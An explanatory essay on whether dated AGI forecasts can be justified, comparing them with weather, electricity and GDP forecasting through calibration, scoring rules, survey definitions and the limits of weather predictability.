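# Can AGI timelines be justified? Long-range technology forecasts compared with forecasts of weather, energy and the economy

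## What a dated forecast says and what can justify it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most or all cognitive work at or above human level, though forecasters' exact definitions differ. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. Company heads, academic researchers, forecasting platforms and policy institutes publish timelines, with central dates from the late 2020s to the 2050s and later. Some critics think these dates are too early or too late, and others hold that nobody knows enough to give a date.

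A forecaster might say that there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, a 60% chance that the country will use at least a third more electricity in 2040 than it does today, or a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. These claims have the same form, but a forecaster would need very different support to justify each one. The rain forecast rests on a physical theory of the atmosphere and many thousands of earlier forecasts, each of which could be checked a day later. The electricity forecaster has meter readings, decades of annual figures and some old forecasts to learn from, but has to guess at the industry, prices and policy of the 2030s. The AGI forecaster has no earlier arrival of AGI to learn from, and may not even agree with other forecasters about what would qualify as AGI.

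### Kinds of forecast

A point forecast gives a single value, such as AGI in 2032. An interval forecast gives a range and a probability, such as an 80% chance of arrival between 2029 and 2050. A full distribution gives a probability for every year and for the possibility that AGI never comes. "50% by 2035" specifies only one point of such a distribution, and very different distributions are consistent with it. Weather forecasters have long considered point forecasts inadequate when given alone. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who thought that leaving out the uncertainty generally reduces a forecast's quality and value more than any other fault.

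A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if some condition holds. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance if spending on AI keeps growing and a 20% chance if it does not, and thinks continued growth is 70% likely. The unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Readers who dispute only the spending forecast can change the 70% and keep the 60% and 20%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research institute RAND, also recommends conditional questions for planning, because an official can't tell much from a 20% chance of an event about whether a given policy would change it.

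A scenario is a story about one way things might go. The best known in this field is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become far more capable. Lifland said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wrote down what it thought most likely on the large matters, then filled in details it knew were individually unlikely, such as the particular goals the AIs end up with. A story can be unlikely as a whole even when each step is likely. If it has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the steps before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Such a scenario can still be well worth reading, but it is not a prediction, and one wrong detail does not refute it.

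### Mode, median and mean

Even a sound probability distribution can mislead when it is reduced to a single year. AGI cannot arrive in the past and might take a very long time, so most published distributions are skewed to the right. They rise quickly to a peak, then decline over decades. In such a distribution, the mode (the most likely year) typically comes first, then the median (the date by which the chance reaches 50%), then the mean (the average of all the dates, weighted by probability).

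An example shows how far apart they can lie. Let the lead time, which is the interval between the forecast and the event, follow a lognormal distribution: its logarithm has the familiar bell shape. Give it a median of 10 years and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the (natural) log scale. The mode is then 10 × e^(−0.64), or 5.3 years, and the mean is 10 × e^(0.32), or 13.8 years. The forecaster could tell one journalist "five years", another "ten" and another "fourteen" without changing her mind or telling a lie. The chance of arrival within the most likely year is only about 7%, and the chance that AGI has come by the mode is about 21%. (If she gives any probability at all to "never", the mean has no finite value, which is a good reason to quote medians.)

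Some newspapers have confused a forecast's mode with its median. The year in the title *AI 2027* was a mode, the single most likely year. When the AI Futures Project published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, compared that year with the new medians. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected this in January 2026 by comparing old medians with new ones. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, defined as AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Neither forecaster had ever been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

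These curves have long tails. A reader of the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (2026) calculated in a comment that Kokotajlo's distribution for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, has its 10th percentile in 2027 and its 90th in 2195. Ord's own forecast is similarly broad. He told Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that his median for transformative AI, by which he means AI able to take over the world or at least double the pace of scientific progress, was 2038. He also could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

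### Calibration and sharpness

Meteorologists want probabilistic forecasts to have two properties, calibration and sharpness. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines calibration to mean that events to which a method gives probability p occur with relative frequency p. For example, about 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain should be wet. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast is, so an interval of three years is sharper than one of thirty. Anyone can make a forecast sharp by recklessly narrowing the interval, because sharpness depends only on the forecast, but nobody can establish calibration without comparing forecasts with outcomes.

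A simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows why calibration alone is not enough. On each of 10,000 occasions, the computer drew a number μ, representing the current state of the weather, from a bell curve with variance 1, then drew the outcome from a bell curve with variance 1 centred on μ. The ideal forecaster knew μ every time. The "climatological" forecaster knew only the long-run record and always issued the same forecast, a bell curve centred on zero with variance 2. The usual test of calibration is whether the outcomes fall at percentiles of the forecast that spread evenly from 0 to 100. Both forecasters passed, although the climatological one's intervals were about 41% wider and did not vary with the day's weather. Two other forecasters, deliberately given biases, also passed or very nearly did. The researchers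 recommend making forecasts as sharp (narrow) as possible while keeping them calibrated.

### Keeping score

A scoring rule puts both properties into one number. The oldest in common use comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to write down anything except what they believed. In its modern form, for one event, the Brier score is

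(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure.) Someone who really believes the probability to be q, and who states p, should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is out of the forecaster's hands. The first vanishes only when p equals q, so honesty is the best policy.

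A forecast that gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2035 would get a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.9025 if AGI arrives by then and 0.0025 if it does not. A 25% forecast would score 0.5625 or 0.0625. The 5% forecast is therefore better by 0.06 if AGI does not arrive and worse by 0.34 if it does, so a forecaster choosing between the two should prefer it only if they think the true chance is below 15%. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

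A forecast's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Brier worked through ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and one who used a climatological figure of 20% would have scored 0.44. Lower scores are better, so the actual forecasters knew more than how often it rains. When Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, reviewed old long-range forecasts, it found that they usually lacked such a baseline. Without one, a forecaster can seem skilled by predicting something almost certain, such as that the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years. Most of the old forecasts also lacked probabilities, which are needed to judge a forecaster's confidence. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed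 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%.

### Why repetition matters

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to each of 100 independent events, and 80 of them occur. A calibrated forecaster would expect 90, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1), which is 3, so 80 is about 3.3 standard deviations too low. A calibrated forecaster would see 80 or fewer events occur in only about one in 500 such series, so overconfidence is a much better explanation than bad luck.

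A single event can't show whether a forecaster's probabilities are calibrated. A calibrated forecaster's 90% predictions fail one time in ten, and a single failure might be that one. The event would still provide some evidence about which of two forecasts was better. If AGI arrives by 2035, a forecaster who gave it a 25% chance deserves some credit over one who gave it 5%, having assigned five times the probability to what happened. If it doesn't arrive by then, the evidence favours the forecaster who said 5%, but only by a factor of 0.95/0.75, or about 1.3.

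One way around this is to score the same people on questions that come due sooner. Many of these concern benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of tasks that developers use to compare AI systems. Sarma and colleagues doubt how far the results carry over. A person may be well calibrated on whether some system will pass 90% on a named test next year but not on when machines will match people in general. The doubt is fair, but a poor record on the near questions would still be a reason to distrust someone on the far one.

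### Base rates, inside view and outside view

When an event has never happened before, forecasters pick a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, and look up the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that set. Forecasting from the base rate is called the outside view, and forecasting from the details of the case is called the inside view. A builder who estimates when a house will be finished by adding up the weeks for foundations, walls and roof is taking the inside view. A client who asks how late the builder's last ten houses were is taking the outside view, and will usually be more accurate. Open Philanthropy reports that many of its staff consider a base rate, when one is available, the best place to start, after which a forecaster can adjust for what is special about the case.

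The first difficulty in forecasting AGI from a base rate is choosing the reference class. Candidates include technologies that a research field set out to build, inventions that transformed the economy, and earlier announcements that human-level AI was near, and each has a different base rate. As an illustration, a constant chance of 1% a year gives about 9% over the nine years to the end of 2035, while 5% a year gives 37%. Reaching 50% in that time requires an annual chance of about 7.4%. Few reference classes would yield such a high rate, so someone who forecasts a 50% chance by 2035 is probably also using an inside view, which draws on benchmark results and the growth of compute (the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system).

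### Three sources of justification

The most direct justification for a forecast is the forecaster's record of accuracy on similar questions. If it rains on 70% of the days when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, that record supports the forecaster's predictions even if they cannot explain their method. But the record justifies a new forecast only if the earlier questions were similar enough to the new one, which can be hard to judge.

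A tested model of the mechanism can support a forecast that reaches further, because it may hold in conditions that have not yet occurred. A weather model uses the laws of physics to compute tomorrow's atmosphere from today's, and the forecast can be checked the next day. Models of AGI timelines typically project compute and then convert it into ability, but only the first step has been tested. Sarma and colleagues rate the trend in compute as a highly robust signal. They rate specific predicted years as weak signals because these have no track record and small changes in the assumptions move the date a long way. The ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict AGI.

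When neither of these is available, a forecaster can still reason explicitly from evidence that others can check. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later revision by the *AI 2027* forecasters, starts from surveys in which employees of the AI company Anthropic estimated how much AI speeds up their coding. Their estimates rose from 1.25 times to four times in seven months. The forecasters say that the employees probably overestimate the effect. They estimate that the gain currently doubles every five months, and that a twentyfold speed-up corresponds to fully automated coding. The merit of this procedure is that readers can challenge every number. Someone who distrusts the surveys can assume a slower doubling and see how far the date moves. Such reasoning supports a probability much less firmly than a long record does, but it is much better than an eminent person naming a year without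 explanation.

A justified forecast can still turn out wrong. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it stays dry on 30% of those days, even though the figure was justified. Someone who picked 2031 from a hat might also turn out to be correct. A forecast's justification therefore has to be judged by the evidence available when it was made.

A wide forecast needs less evidence than a narrow one. Someone who gives 80% to the years 2029 to 2031 needs evidence against 2028, 2034 and 2050, while someone whose 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2060 needs far less. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that the lasting disagreement among well-informed people is itself a reason for a wide distribution, since a narrow one implies that most of them are almost certainly wrong. But a wide distribution also has to be justified. A forecaster who, out of modesty, spreads the probability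 evenly over the next 200 years gives AGI only a 4.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, and needs reasons for that figure as much as someone who says 50%.

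## Defining the event: what has to happen for AGI to have arrived

A forecast can only be scored if people agree on the outcome. American forecasters count a day as wet if the gauge collects at least a hundredth of an inch, so two people who read the same gauge will nearly always agree on whether it rained. Before anyone asks how good the evidence for an AGI forecast is, the forecast should face a similar test of whether two honest judges, given the same facts, would agree on whether AGI had arrived.

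Researchers today may well disagree about whether AGI has arrived, even when they are given the same definition. In early October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the poll, reports that 22.3% answered that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. A small online poll is a poor guide to what the whole field believes, but these researchers disagreed about AI systems they could all look at. Some may have rated the systems' abilities more highly than others did, or they may have interpreted "a wide range" differently, and the poll doesn't show which.

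People outside the poll disagree too. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that the best current AI should count as AGI. Ord would set a somewhat higher standard but accepts that the matter is already debatable. In September, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman hinted that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* report.

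### Capability, deployment and transformation

Some forecasters who seem to disagree about AGI are predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events. A capability exists once any system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when businesses and the public widely use products with that capability. Transformation begins when AI measurably changes productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

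The gaps between these dates can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electric power. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, since companies can distribute software almost instantly (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment. AI is already widely used, but *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere*, a mid-2026 post on the blog Second Thoughts, concluded that it had made very little clear difference to the world at large, with a few exceptions. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $47 billion, still a tiny fraction of 1% of the world economy.

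Judges would have trouble telling whether any of the three events had happened. A company might keep a new capability secret, and success on benchmarks might not show that a system can do the corresponding work. Transformation would be harder to hide, but wars, the after-effects of Covid and policy changes also affect economic figures, so two judges could see the same rise in productivity and disagree about whether AI had caused it. Even a careful definition can cover more than one stage. Ord counts AI as transformative if it is able to take over the world, which is a capability, or if it has doubled the pace of progress or made half of all people permanently unemployable, which are effects that might come many years later.

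### What AI researchers forecast under two definitions

The best evidence of how much the definition matters comes from four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, run by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The first survey, in 2016, went to 1,634 researchers, and 352 of them (21%) replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The second, in the summer of 2022, used almost identical questions (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The third, in the autumn of 2023, drew researchers from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 people replied, 15% of those contacted (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

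Each survey included two versions of nearly the same question. One was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about full automation of labour, which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, the researchers told respondents to ignore jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

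AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
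|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 figure for HLMI as 2059, then changed it after cleaning the data.)

Between 2022 and 2023 the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labour 48 years earlier. Those are large changes for little more than a year, but the gap between the two dates is larger, at 69 years in 2023 and 56 in the latest survey. It is hard to see how both dates could be right, because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should therefore be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one.

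Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so someone who expects a war or a collapse might give a later date for full automation. Respondents asked about full automation had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some may also have forecast adoption despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues read the question that way, describing full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

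The answers also depend on whether the researchers ask for a number of years or a probability. They gave half the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. They gave the other half fixed intervals, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probability of arrival within each. For HLMI in 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34, although the definition and the kind of respondent were the same. That gap is slightly larger than the ten to fifteen years that Sarma and colleagues give as the usual effect of framing within a definition. Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts, and the published estimate of 2047 weights them equally.

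Grace and colleagues got the 2047 date by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%, so it is not the middle answer in a list of dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 10% and 5%. Their average is 35%, but the middle answer is 10%, and either could reasonably be reported as what researchers think. The fitting matters even more for full automation of labour. Respondents asked for probabilities at fixed intervals usually gave none for anything more than fifty years away, so a date 93 years away depends heavily on how their curves continue after the last answer.

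The shift toward earlier dates is better supported than any of the dates themselves. AI Impacts used both formats in 2022 and 2023, and even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Grace and colleagues also found that the wider pool of venues made no notable difference. The sample could still be unrepresentative. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a different regional mix would have produced a different year. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented in the 2024 survey, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts recruited. The 2042 figure also reflects what people thought in December 2024, which is a long time ago in this field.

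### Comparing written criteria

Individual forecasters' definitions, several of which Ord collects, vary at least as much. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median of 2032 is for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does, in any white-collar work. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Part of the thirteen-year gap may reflect these different definitions rather than greater scepticism on Erdil's part, because an AI that learned as easily as a person might still be some way from automating every remote job. Definitions also affect policy advice. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

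Forecasting platforms need a precise definition of AGI because they eventually have to close the question and score the answers. They write resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the event has happened. Metaculus, a platform that combines its users' predictions, has two well-known questions on AGI. Its question on "weakly general AI", as first written, requires a single system that can pass a Turing test (in which judges try to tell a machine from a person through conversation), resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question, on the "first general AI system", requires passing a two-hour Turing test with judges who are deliberately trying to expose the machine, high scores on tests of expert knowledge and programming, and enough skill with robotics to assemble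 a model car from instructions.

Two judges would probably agree on whether a system met most of these criteria, but a system might meet all of them and still be unable to do an accountant's job for a month. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the platforms' dates earlier than those of researchers who have a broader idea of AGI in mind, because criteria that anyone can check tend to describe something narrower, which is usually easier to achieve. An extreme case is defining AGI by the amount of computation used in training. Judges could agree on the number if the developer disclosed it, but they would learn little from it about what the system could do.

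Forecasters can also choose a narrow event because it matters in itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher". This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than keep a team of the world's best researchers but have no AI. The forecasters all expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is much more specific than "AGI in 2027", but no company is likely to face the choice in this definition, so outsiders would have to guess what it would prefer. They would also have to agree on what counts as a substantial slowdown, or the forecasters could blame one if the forecast failed.

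### Uneven abilities and vague boundaries

Critics of AGI forecasts often object that there is no single threshold to cross. Current AI is far better than most people at some things and surprisingly poor at others, a pattern researchers call jagged. If this continues, a system may be superhuman at mathematics years before it can remember a client's preferences from one month to the next. By the time its weakest ability reached human level, its strongest would be far past that level. "Human level" would then describe a long period, and the arrival date would depend on which abilities one cared about.

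An overall score doesn't solve the problem, because a system could score highly and still lack an essential ability. Sarma and colleagues describe an attempt by Dan Hendrycks and others to measure AI against a psychological theory that divides human cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with serious weaknesses in long-term memory. If the domains count equally, a system could score 90% with no long-term memory at all, a condition that would keep a person from holding down most jobs.

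Survey answers suggest that the last few abilities could take a long time. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are currently paid to do. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of these tasks within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. By these forecasts, going from 90% to 99% would take another 25 years, as long as it took to reach 90%. Two people could therefore agree about every detail of AI's future and still give dates for AGI a generation apart, if one defines it as AI that can do most human tasks and the other as AI that can do all of them.

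Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, take the objection further and deny that AGI is a milestone. In their view, no level of capability would have sudden effects on the economy, because businesses would still need years to reorganise around it. So even if everyone agreed on a definition, businesses and governments would learn little about what to do from the date a system met it. This is a good reason not to treat the date a system reaches some capability as the date of an economic revolution. It is a weaker objection to thresholds that could matter before a system is widely used. An AI that could automate AI research might speed up its own developer's progress without any customer buying it. Sarma and colleagues also warn that systems short of AGI could be dangerous in cybersecurity or biological research.

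Ord agrees that the boundary is vague but thinks the concept is still useful. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers climbing the mountain can't tell exactly when they enter the cloud, because the haze thickens gradually and later thins in the same way. But when they see the cloud from the valley, they have good reason to plan for poor visibility and bring a rope. The idea of being "inside the cloud" is useful for that planning, though much less useful once they reach the cloud's edge.

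His argument works well, but its strength depends on how far away the forecast date is. Suppose that reasonable definitions of AGI give arrival dates up to six years apart. That gap would hardly have mattered to a forecaster in 2016 who expected AGI in about 45 years, but it is longer than the entire lead time for someone who now says "2030". The people who forecast AGI soonest therefore have the greatest need for a precise definition.

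### Turning "AGI by 2030" into a question

Even the date in "AGI by 2030" is ambiguous. It could mean the beginning or the end of 2030, and a year matters when only a few are left. A resolvable version might read: "By 31 December 2030, will a single AI system complete at least 90% of 500 tasks, drawn at random from the desk work in a published list of occupations, at least as well as the median professional in each occupation?" Three professionals would judge each task by majority vote, without knowing whether a person or a machine did the work. The question also needs rules on how long the system may take, whether people may help it, and what happens if nobody runs the test.

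Suppose a forecaster gives this a 50% chance. The table below adds requirements one at a time, with invented probabilities. The median dates follow from these probabilities if the time from the start of 2027 to the event has the same kind of skewed distribution as in the earlier example, a lognormal with a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log scale.

| Requirement added | Chance of meeting it by the end of 2030, given the rows above | Chance of meeting all so far by then | Median date for meeting all so far |
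|---|---|---|---|
| The question as written | 50% | 50% | End of 2030 |
| 99% of the tasks instead of 90% | 60% | 30% | Early 2033 |
| Lower cost than the professional | 80% | 24% | Early 2034 |
| Independent testers have published the result | 75% | 18% | Spring 2035 |
| Physical work as well as desk work | 30% | 5% | Mid-2041 |

The forecaster's view of AI is the same in the first row and the last, but her median has moved by more than ten years. Adding a requirement can never make the event more likely, so it either leaves the date unchanged or moves it later. But replacing a broad idea with a list of tests can move the date earlier, as Sarma and colleagues suspect has happened on the forecasting platforms.

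### Kilowatt-hours and GDP

A forecaster of electricity use has much less to define. Meters measure electricity in kilowatt-hours, each of which is 3.6 million joules. Statisticians still have to decide whether to include losses in power lines and the rooftop solar power that households use themselves, but they write down the decision and apply it every year.

Like AGI, gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces, is an abstraction whose boundaries people had to invent. By international convention, statisticians include an estimate of the rent that homeowners would pay to live in their own houses, but leave out unpaid cooking and childcare. If a man marries his housekeeper and stops paying her, GDP falls even though she does the same work. Changes in method can also change the figures. In 2014 Nigeria's statisticians updated how they measured the economy, giving proper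 weight to industries such as telecoms and film, and the country's measured GDP rose by 89%.

Anyone who had forecast Nigeria's GDP for that year would have needed to know which figure counted, and could have found out, because the statistical office published both the old and new series and explained the difference. A GDP forecaster can name the agency, series and release that will be used to judge the forecast, so people who disagree about what GDP ought to include can still agree on whether the forecast was right. No agency publishes a figure for AGI, so forecasters have to write the rules themselves, and they need to do so before the systems arrive and everyone has a stake in the answer.

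## Weather, climate and economic output as standards of comparison

Meteorologists, climate scientists and economists can all check their forecasts against agreed measurements, but their success has varied widely. Meteorologists can usefully forecast large weather systems about ten days ahead. Climate scientists in the 1970s predicted the average warming of the following decades fairly well, while economists often fail to foresee a recession less than a year away. The reasons for these differences help show what an AGI forecaster would need.

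### How a weather forecast works

The atmosphere obeys known laws of physics. Differences in pressure push the wind according to Newton's laws of motion, and air warms and cools according to the conservation of energy. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes and give each one a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. A computer works out how these values will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation from the new values. *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes the model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ran in 2016. Its boxes were about 9 km across and stacked in 137 layers, which made over 900 million grid points. Each step covered 7.5 minutes, so a 15-day forecast took 2,880 steps. Many clouds are smaller than a box, so modellers use simplified formulas for their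 average effect.

The computer must also start from the present state of the atmosphere, which nobody can measure everywhere. ECMWF estimates this state by combining readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with its own previous short-range forecast (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The estimate always contains errors, so forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting states, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. ECMWF (2025) describes an ensemble of 51 runs. If rain falls on London in 36 of them, the simplest forecast is a 71% chance of rain.

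That figure is well calibrated only if the runs differ from one another by about as much as they differ from the real weather. If they are too alike, the forecaster will be overconfident. Forecasters can find this out quickly because they see the outcome within days and then forecast again. For example, ECMWF's routine checks showed that its ensemble of tropical cyclone positions had gone from too tightly bunched to too spread out. A centre that issues one rain forecast a day for 1,000 towns has 365,000 scored forecasts after a year. Neighbouring towns often get the same rain, so these amount to far fewer independent tests, but still plenty to correct forecasts of 90% that should have been 75%.

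### Why small errors grow

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz compared pairs of computer forecasts that began from almost the same state. Lorenz (1975) reported that small errors in global models generally doubled every two to four days. The growth slowed as the errors became large, and it stopped when the forecast was no better than a realistic weather map picked at random.

Suppose the starting temperature is wrong by 0.25 °C and the error doubles every two days. After ten days the error has reached 8 °C, and the forecast is probably no better than a guess. If better instruments halve the starting error, it reaches 8 °C on day 12 instead. RealClimate (2008), a blog by climate scientists, makes the general point that each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by only one doubling time. Reaching 30 days would take ten halvings of the original error, so meteorologists would need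 to know the starting temperature to within about 0.00024 °C.

On these assumptions a 30-day forecast would be absurdly expensive, but there would be no absolute limit on how far ahead meteorologists could forecast. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, gave a reason to think there is one. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, from gusts to storms that cover half a continent. Errors in the small motions double much faster, then spread to larger ones. Suppose that removing all errors in motions larger than 100 km adds two days of useful forecast, that doing the same down to 50 km adds one more day, down to 25 km another half day, and so on. The total gain would never exceed four days, however small the motions from which errors were removed. Researchers call this the "real" butterfly effect, and it is a stronger claim than the familiar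 one that small causes can have large effects.

Lorenz estimated the limit of weather predictability at slightly over two weeks. The figure was slightly older, and *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces it to a 1960s computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. Later models with much faster error growth have given similar limits, so the estimate no longer depends on that early calculation.

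In some of the most detailed experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran ECMWF's model for 20 days from six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016, with ten runs each time. The runs in one set started with differences as large as the real uncertainty about the starting state, and those in the other with differences a tenth as large. Runs in the first set differed as much as randomly chosen weather maps after 10 to 12 days, and runs in the second after 14 to 15. One December run from the second set predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States 15 days ahead. Northern Europe was actually more than 5 °C colder than usual, and most of the United States was near normal.

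An equation that Lorenz first proposed, in a slightly modified form, fitted the results surprisingly well:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the energy of the wind error as a fraction of its maximum, α is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems, and β is the rate at which errors arrive from smaller scales. The last factor slows the growth as ε approaches 1. For illustration, suppose α = 0.6 and β = 0.001 per day. The wind error then doubles about every 2.3 days while errors are moderate, and an error that starts at 1.5% of the maximum energy reaches 90% after 10.4 days. Cutting the starting wind error to a tenth cuts its energy to a hundredth, and the error then takes 14.2 days to reach 90%. Removing the starting error would extend that to only 14.3 days, about three and a half hours more.

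The limit also depends on the size of the weather feature being predicted. In these experiments, forecasts would lose all skill within three days for features smaller than 200 km and within ten days for those smaller than 1,000 km. The estimates assume that errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere, which nobody can check directly. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned both the method and the experiments, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) defended them.

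### What AI weather models have changed

AI weather models learn from about forty years of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, and they have improved forecasts considerably in the past few years. ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own AI model, the AIFS, in 2025. Its errors are 5 to 15% smaller than those of ECMWF's physics model for most variables up to 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. For rainfall, it gives up to a day of extra lead time. Google DeepMind's model has also given American hurricane forecasters about an extra day, with three-day forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

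These gains all fall within the two-week limit, but they are still remarkable because many experts had doubted that anyone could forecast well from past weather alone. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions an estimate that it would take 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate was for a forecaster who searches the records for a day almost exactly like today and sees what happened next. Neural networks learn a general rule for how one day's weather turns into the next. The estimate may have been sound for the search method, but it was a very poor guide to how hard it is to forecast from past weather. People who say that AGI is impossible with current methods also risk judging a whole problem by one way of solving it.

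The AI models also lack the real butterfly effect. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues made the starting differences between runs extremely small, the runs did not separate rapidly as they do in a physics model. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested the idea on Pangu-Weather, an AI model with four versions, each trained to predict a different interval. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version showed something close to it, but its forecasts lasted only 2 days. An AI model may therefore predict large weather systems well partly because it leaves out small disturbances, which makes it a doubtful tool for finding out how predictable the real atmosphere is.

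One result seemed to break the limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) repeatedly adjusted the starting state of GraphCast, another AI model, until its forecast matched the weather that had followed. Their best forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments required knowing the outcome. But if some starting state within ordinary measurement error leads to an accurate month-long forecast, the atmosphere might be more predictable than meteorologists had thought.

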